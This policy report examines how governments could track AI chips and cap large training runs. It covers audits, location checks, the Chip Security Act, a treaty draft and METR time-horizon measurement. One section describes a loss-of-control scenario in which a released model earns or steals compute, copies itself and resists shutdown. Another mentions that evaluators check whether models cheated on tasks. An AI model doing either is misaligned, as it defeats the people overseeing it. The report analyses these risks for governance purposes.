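Cloud companies already hold much of the other useful information. To bill customers, they record which chips each customer used, for how long and with what networking. Ansari describes a proposal for them to count chip-hours and send a warning when a customer approaches a legal threshold. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A warning at half the threshold would come after 3.5 million chip-hours, and the company wouldn't need to look at the customer's code or data. But each company sees only what happens on its own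 machines, so a regulator would have to combine reports from all of them and would still learn nothing about private data centres.

### Audits

An auditor can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. Checking a random sample is usually enough. If 5% of the chips are missing and the auditor looks for 60 chips picked at random from the records, the chance of finding all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So 60 checks would reveal the problem about 95% of the time. Detecting a 1% shortfall as reliably would take about 300 checks.

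Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections do.

Ansari finds no technical obstacle to data centre inspections. But inspections take a lot of labour, and an audit covers only the state of the site on one day. Counting chips also doesn't show what they have computed, and audits thorough enough to detect deliberate deception about this are not yet feasible.

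### How signal delay limits distance

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted "landmark" server sends it a random challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than light could travel in half that time:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres.

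A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Each millisecond of network delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance, so landmark servers need to be fairly close to where chips are allowed. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

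TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites former engineer Tim Fist, who expects this method to identify the country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a Georgetown University estimate that the best possible accuracy is about 20 miles. That can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, but export officials usually only need to know the country.

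Location checks don't show who is using a chip, so they can't detect a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia. Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary might be able to fool the checks. Officials should treat a confirmed location as good evidence and still send auditors to some of the sites that pass.

### Hardware that reports or limits workloads

A government would need information from the chips themselves to learn what they are computing. The H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory use and power. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to mislead a regulator.

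The H100 also has a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can sign statements about the software it runs. A developer could in principle use one to prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a threshold. But Ansari reports that current versions only protect work on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

More ambitious designs would limit a chip's computation as well as report it. One would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down unless a regulator renews the licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%, although Ansari suspects that good protection against tampering would take more. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it could count computation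 and enforce rules. A milder version would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. As a commercial precedent, Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

Such hardware could be useful even if it can be broken. Ansari suggests that evading it should cost a company more than complying, and that a state that tampers with its chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

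### Readiness and lead times

Ansari sorts 20 hardware measures into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" measures have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari does not list cluster registers separately, but rates reporting above a compute threshold as currently deployable.

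| Measure | Readiness | Lead time | Chips already sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable | Months | Covered |
| Register of large clusters | Deployable | Months | Covered |
| On-site audits | Deployable | Months, longer for a large inspectorate | Covered |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Up to a year | Covered |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | About a year | Some models |
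| Register of individual chips | Near-term | One to two years | Only if owners declare them |
| Chips that meter, prove or limit workloads | Requires R&D | Five and a half to eight years | Mostly need new designs |
| Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | Speculative | Unknown | Need new designs |

The lead time for chips that meter, prove or limit workloads comes from an estimate for on-chip mechanisms that Ansari cites. The other lead times are rough estimates based on how fast BIS has issued rules and on the deadlines in the Chip Security Act.

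It is still uncertain how many existing chips can support location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on the H100. But according to Voltgrid News, the signed reports in Nvidia's own tracking tool work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners also have to install the software, and anyone holding smuggled chips has no reason to do so.

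A rule that applied only to new chips would cover most of the world's compute fairly quickly if the supply keeps growing. If the stock of AI chips doubled each year and nobody scrapped any, chips from before the rule would make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three. The rule would not affect chips that had already disappeared.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips through the Chip Security Act. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to include that bill and two others on chips in the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The other two are the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18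 months.

A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled public support for the bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final text, so the details could still change.

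The clearest guide to those details is a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. The permitted types include:

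- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks by timed signals

So a "chip security mechanism" could be an audit or a company statement rather than part of the chip's design. Commerce could meet the deadline with these alone, and it could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and end user, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking compliance with any later treaty.

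Huizenga's text also expressly does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, mechanisms that restrict a chip to certain places, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, though it does not forbid them. Commerce could waive the text's requirements if they put American chips at an undue disadvantage against foreign ones, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

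If the president signs the bill with these deadlines at the end of December 2026, Commerce will have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. It would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take two more years to require them. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. The extra six months matter most in the short scenario, though Commerce could act before the deadlines.

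### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

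Foster's account is secondhand evidence from a supporter of the bill, and Nvidia's own actions are more persuasive. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar for its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

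Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone imported more chips than that. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

The two positions also concern somewhat different tasks. Nvidia has shown that it can find the country of a chip whose owner cooperates, but nobody has shown at a global scale that the same method reliably catches owners who don't. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection and calls location technology brittle. Supporters reply that the industry can't demand a worldwide test while opposing worldwide use. They are right that some deployment has to come first, and the bill would let Commerce start with audits and add signal checks where they prove reliable. Because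 audits alone would satisfy the law, "potentially infeasible" is too strong a description of the requirement as a whole.

### Privacy, security and sales

Some tracking measures intrude on privacy more than others. A location check reveals little beyond roughly where a chip is. Detailed cloud records can reveal when a company is starting a large project, and Ansari warns that leaks could expose commercial and strategic secrets. An oppressive government could also misuse a chip register to control who can use computing power. European privacy law complicates sending such records to American officials, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws. Regulators could avoid much of the problem by collecting totals and warnings instead of a continuous record of each customer's work.

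Security experts worry more about what an attacker could do with a mandatory feature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a US government scheme from the 1990s for encrypted phones that officials could unlock. Only one commercial phone used it. The comparison fits remote off-switches better than location checks, because someone who took over an off-switch could shut down a data centre, while a location check only requires a chip to reply to a timed request. Audits add no software. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill postpones more invasive features, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

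Location checks have a very small direct cost for exporters. A cost of $1 million spread over 100,000 chips is $10 per chip, or about 0.03% of the average $34,000 that Megaspeed paid. Delay and distrust could cost exporters much more. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin complained that the November export rule adds another layer of compliance for honest customers who have already been vetted, but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approved.

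Tracking could increase sales. Huizenga's text would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and BIS could speed up approvals for buyers who accept those mechanisms. Remote off-switches would reduce sales. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist any system that lets the United States disable their chips from abroad, and considers remote disablement politically speculative even if engineers can build it.

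The simpler measures seem worthwhile for the information they would provide. With a current register, Nvidia's auditors would have known where to look for the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that they couldn't find at first. BIS would also know whether its controls are failing because smugglers evade them or because the rules permit too much, problems that need different remedies.

### Why tracking is called useful under every timeline

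The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends near-term measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. These include tracking American chip sales and funding research on verification technology. IFP also proposes building a fully verifiable data centre where engineers could test the technology.

Basic tracking meets this standard well. If AI does most AI research by 2028, officials will have to enforce chip controls with whatever tools are ready, and records and audits can be ready within months. If that takes until the 2030s, later hardware rules can build on an accurate register. If progress stalls, tracking will still help the government enforce export laws and may let it approve sales it would otherwise refuse. Waiting does harm in every case because officials may never find chips that left the factory without a record.

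The argument is weaker for chips that limit what their owners can do with them, because their long lead time makes the decision to require them depend much more on the timeline. Even the simpler measures need people to act on the results. If BIS receives reports of missing chips but has no investigators to send, tracking will add to its paperwork without stopping much smuggling.

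## Keeping the ability to cap or halt large training runs

A government that knows where AI chips are could also limit the training runs done on them. No country has such a limit today. Preparing for one is a separate and much less burdensome decision than imposing it. Governments have reason to prepare because officials may someday want a cap urgently and find it is too late, either because too many chips have disappeared or because developers no longer need large training runs to build dangerous models.

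### What a strict cap would involve

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with a very low cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

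| Training run | Rule | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under $21,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition officials must approve and monitor it | $21,000 to $2.1 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Over $2.1 million |

A cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. That level is a tenth of the EU's threshold and roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train today's leading models. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), both from 2025, would have been illegal to train under this limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will have made a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

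The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is much stricter than a register, because inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to every larger cluster.

At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A single hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade monitoring but could hardly break the ban. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years the same 16 chips could take little more than two months to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI as well. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving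 cars.

An official who finds this extreme may still want some of the infrastructure it requires. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the compute of today's leading models, would take about 800,000 H100s a year to reach, so inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites, as long as developers couldn't split a run among many smaller ones.

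### Why limit training and not use

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so limits on use are much harder to enforce. Barnett, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

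Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem either. Developers make many copies of the weights during training and save intermediate versions. Even if a company destroyed all of them, nobody has a reliable way to prove it to a rival government.

Models that can automate AI research are especially hard to contain, because they could find better algorithms just by running. A training cap works best if it takes effect before anyone builds such a model. Once one exists, governments would also have to monitor inference, either by looking for forbidden work or by checking that chips run only approved models.

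Both the treaty and Barnett's plan assume that existing models are safe enough to leave running. That assumption is getting weaker as models do more of the research at companies such as Anthropic and get better at cyberattacks. If AI does most AI research by 2028, a cap that takes three years to negotiate will take effect after the models it was meant to prevent have been built.

### How governments could lose the option

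Barnett lists, in four groups, 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily each could be reversed.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untracked hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Eroding thresholds | Better algorithms; new AI methods, including heavier use of inference | Training across many small clusters; failed research restrictions | |
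| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Lost political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

**Untracked hardware.** Smuggled chips leave few records. Governments may also hide chips in military sites or stockpile them when they expect a ban. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but a small share can be enough to break a cap. The trade gap between Malaysia and China is equivalent to about 90,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s and gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

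A developer could evade computing thresholds by training one model over the internet across many permitted clusters. Regulators might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. Regulators have no comparable response to better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, compute controls would no longer work.

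**Dangerous models.** Every item in this group is almost impossible to reverse. Barnett's worst case is a released model that can earn or steal computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown. RAND researchers have studied countermeasures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and even those might fail.

**Limits may become politically infeasible.** Businesses and armies may come to depend on AI, and investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies can lobby against limits, perhaps using their own persuasive systems. A war between the United States and China would make inspections nearly impossible.

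These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Hidden chips wear out, for example, so a government that stopped further smuggling might slowly recover from past losses. But the broad pattern seems right, since leaders can change their minds about inspections within months, while a published algorithm or a leaked model is permanent. So the current lack of support for a cap is a poor reason to neglect the technical groundwork, especially as Barnett expects no reliable warning before a point of no return.

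### What it would cost to keep the option

Barnett makes five recommendations, none of which would stop any training now. He calls their costs relatively small but gives no figures. The cost estimates below are rough judgements based on experience with chip controls and tracking.

| Recommendation | What governments would do | Cost now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track existing chips | Find stockpiles, fight smuggling, require location checks on new chips and steer small buyers toward cloud services | Around $10 a chip for location checks, plus inspectors' salaries; fewer small firms own their chips |
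| Keep the chip supply chain concentrated | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines | Lost sales in America, Europe and Japan; possible Chinese retaliation |
| Develop ways to monitor chips | Fund research or require manufacturers to do it | Research money and several years of engineering |
| Track AI capabilities | Require reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks; protect whistleblowers; perhaps station inspectors at AI companies | Modest for companies that already report under state or EU law, higher with resident inspectors |
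| Begin diplomacy | Exchange data centre locations and news of internal AI progress with China | Officials' time and some loss of secrecy |

Keeping the supply chain concentrated is probably the most expensive, and chip controls may work against it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while trying to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A strong Chinese chip industry would be outside any control the United States could impose alone.

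The advice to favour cloud services also conflicts somewhat with the November rule on rented computing. Chips in a few large data centres are easier to find and shut down later than chips scattered among small owners. But renting data-centre chips to Chinese developers helps those developers now. A government could reduce the conflict by encouraging rental at home and in allied countries while still restricting Chinese customers.

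### How rival states could check each other

Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a cap on training runs without a way to verify that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each country is using its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared clusters. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six mostly independent ways to gather the evidence.

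Governments could use three of these methods fairly soon because they depend on people. Whistleblowers can report violations, inspectors can interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies can use their existing methods. It is hard to know how well this works, since a small, loyal team might keep a violation secret.

The other three depend on hardware:

- **Features inside the chips** would record traces of the work for confidential analysis. Each side would need proof that the other had not tampered with the chip's design.
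- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then compare it with the work that the operator declared.
- **Sensors** would measure physical signs such as power use. A small cluster that both sides trust would rerun parts of the declared training to check the results. The sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for everything the data centre did.

Parts of all three don't exist yet. Engineers still need software that can use network data to check whether a cluster ran only the declared work. They also need trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and better predictions of how much power a given job should use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress.

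*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of individual measures. "High" means there are no technical obstacles, "medium" means significant work is needed, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

| Readiness | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| High | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting chip factories verifiably, protecting whistleblowers |
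| Medium | Moving chips into declared data centres, securing model weights, identifying and banning dangerous research |
| Low | Location tracking built into chips, monitoring workloads through hardware or software, monitoring consumer computers |

Nvidia's tracking software has improved the outlook for location checks since 2025, but only for owners who cooperate.

A bigger problem is that inspectors would have to detect relatively small training runs. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for runs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s running for three months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the threshold of the proposed ban. Measurement errors could hide smaller runs. If sensors at a 20,000-chip data centre were off by 2%, an operator could secretly use 2% of the chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 72 days. A cap near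 today's frontier would be much easier to verify than the one in the MIRI draft.

Inspections of this kind have a precedent in the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. Missiles were easier to count than computations, though, and inspectors could count them without reading a company's trade secrets.

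### The case against a halt

A long halt could delay medical discoveries and other gains from better AI, and it would hurt companies and investors. Scher and colleagues accept these losses but argue that people would keep today's AI and that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. An official who thinks the risk is 1%, or that a pause would barely reduce it, could reasonably accept the recommendations on tracking and still reject the treaty.

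An agreement to pause could fail if a rival cheats or quits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, other countries might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, chip embargoes and, if those fail, stronger action to disrupt forbidden projects, which Barnett says could include military force in extreme cases. These measures make the agreement more credible but also create a new way for a war to start.

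Verification can expose a secret project, but it can't stop a government from openly leaving the agreement and taking over the monitored chips on its territory. With a million H100s working together at 40% of peak speed, that government could match the training compute of today's leading models in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend the delay to a decade or more, but it would also end most uses of AI, so they prefer to rely on monitoring and the will to respond.

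If factories keep producing chips during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis cite a projection that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, effective compute would grow 90-fold over a two-year pause. Restricting research would remove the ninefold gain from algorithms, but the tenfold growth in chips would remain.

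Their paper therefore considers halting the production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify this with satellite images and electricity data, without seeing anyone's code. A production halt achieves less the longer governments wait, because existing chips keep working. A less drastic option is to raise the cap in small steps when the pause ends, but the agreement would then have to survive just when members most want to leave it.

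Tracking researchers and inspecting computations could help an oppressive government. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, control over superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. That is a good reason to worry about companies, but it doesn't make government surveillance safe. More practical protections would be to inspect only very large clusters and to require several parties to approve any shutdown, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit makes it hard to restrict inspections to very large clusters.

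**Restrictions on research.** Scher and colleagues think banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative because one discovery can undo years of limits on hardware. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh. They compare the restrictions to secrecy about nuclear weapons. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant research.

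Limits on research seem the weakest part of the proposal. AI researchers publish much of their work and can move abroad. The line between a safer specialised model and a better general one is also often unclear. If AI systems start doing most of the research, inspectors will have to watch computers as well as people. But Barnett doubts that governments could restrain AI for more than a few months without research limits. A cap without them is therefore best seen as a way to gain time.

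**A shorter pause.** Some AI companies hope to use early advanced systems to work out how to make later ones safe. If that works, a brief pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that the early systems may be unable to do this, or may not be trustworthy themselves. They concede that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially. Since nobody knows how long the safety work would take, an agreement with fixed review dates may be easier to negotiate than one that could last for decades.

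### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have announced nothing that would cap training. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel to handle AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

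Their leaders were further apart in public. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while President Trump resisted curbs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries kept discussing guardrails even as Trump publicly rejected them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The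 leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These talks resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues propose, which begin with building confidence and sharing information. An incident channel could be useful even if the talks go no further. Inspecting data centres would require far more trust, and Bessent still described American technological leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

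Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 countries to agree a broader "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

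The announcement mentions no limit on compute. But Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, which is also what Barnett most wants governments to detect in time. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. If those standards required companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated, governments would get some of the information they need to decide on a cap, without having to agree on one first.

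## Choosing what to measure and reading the measurements

Officials can't directly measure how long it will be before AI does most AI research, but they can track things that would look different if that point were close, such as how hard a task models can complete or how much of a company's research models do. For each measure, officials need to know how old the latest reading is, who produced it, how it could be wrong and which policy tool it can inform. For example, evidence that a model can break into company networks is a reason to test models more strictly, but it doesn't help find smuggled chips.

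### RAND's list, and what has changed since

Sarma and colleagues list five areas to watch and describe where each stood in early 2026, though most of those descriptions are already out of date. The list is still a good place to start because it links each area to a dispute about timelines. For example, tests of novel reasoning provide evidence on whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI.

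| Area | Early 2026, according to RAND | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel reasoning | Models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | FrontierMath's hardest tier almost fully solved |
| AI research automation | Large productivity gains, but people direct the research | Progress at one leading company about twice as fast as before |
| Economic usefulness | Some workers more productive, no effect visible in national statistics | Leading models still below an employee's standard on real work at Epoch AI |
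| Compute investment | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Largest runs cost about $2 billion at rental prices |
| Security-related abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Two models able to take over a hardened company network unaided |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good models from better ones. Sarma and colleagues' entry for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation, was doubtful from the start, because elsewhere in the same review they give a score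 of roughly 85% for a Google model in February.

Benchmarks often saturate within two years, and developers can also influence them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Meta once submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard and released a different one. Officials who want a lasting measure should look for one that testers can keep making harder, with questions the developers haven't seen.

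### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

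To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the participants as skilled people with about five years' experience, on average, in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it write and run code. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

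p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of h, so a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours. The 80% horizon is the better measure for judging whether AI can replace staff, because a worker who fails half the time needs a lot of supervision.

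The 27 hours is the time a person would need, and models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

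An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to check whether the model cheated. METR waits until a model is public before publishing its horizon, and it skips some models. If a company uses a model internally for 3.6 months before release, the published horizon is about half of what the company's internal models have already reached.

### How far to trust the number

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

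With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by only a little over four months. At the present rate, models would reach a horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, around September 2027. If today's estimate of 27 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves to May 2027 or January 2028. The choice of trend matters more. METR (2026) found in its original data that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and a return to that rate would delay the month-long horizon until about May 2028.

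Readings are least reliable when a model is close to the limit of the test. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the forecast already looked much too low. November's reading of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks. An official who had changed policy because of the March reading would have been reacting partly to noise.

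The long tasks were part of the problem, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth in horizons exaggerated the growth in ability.

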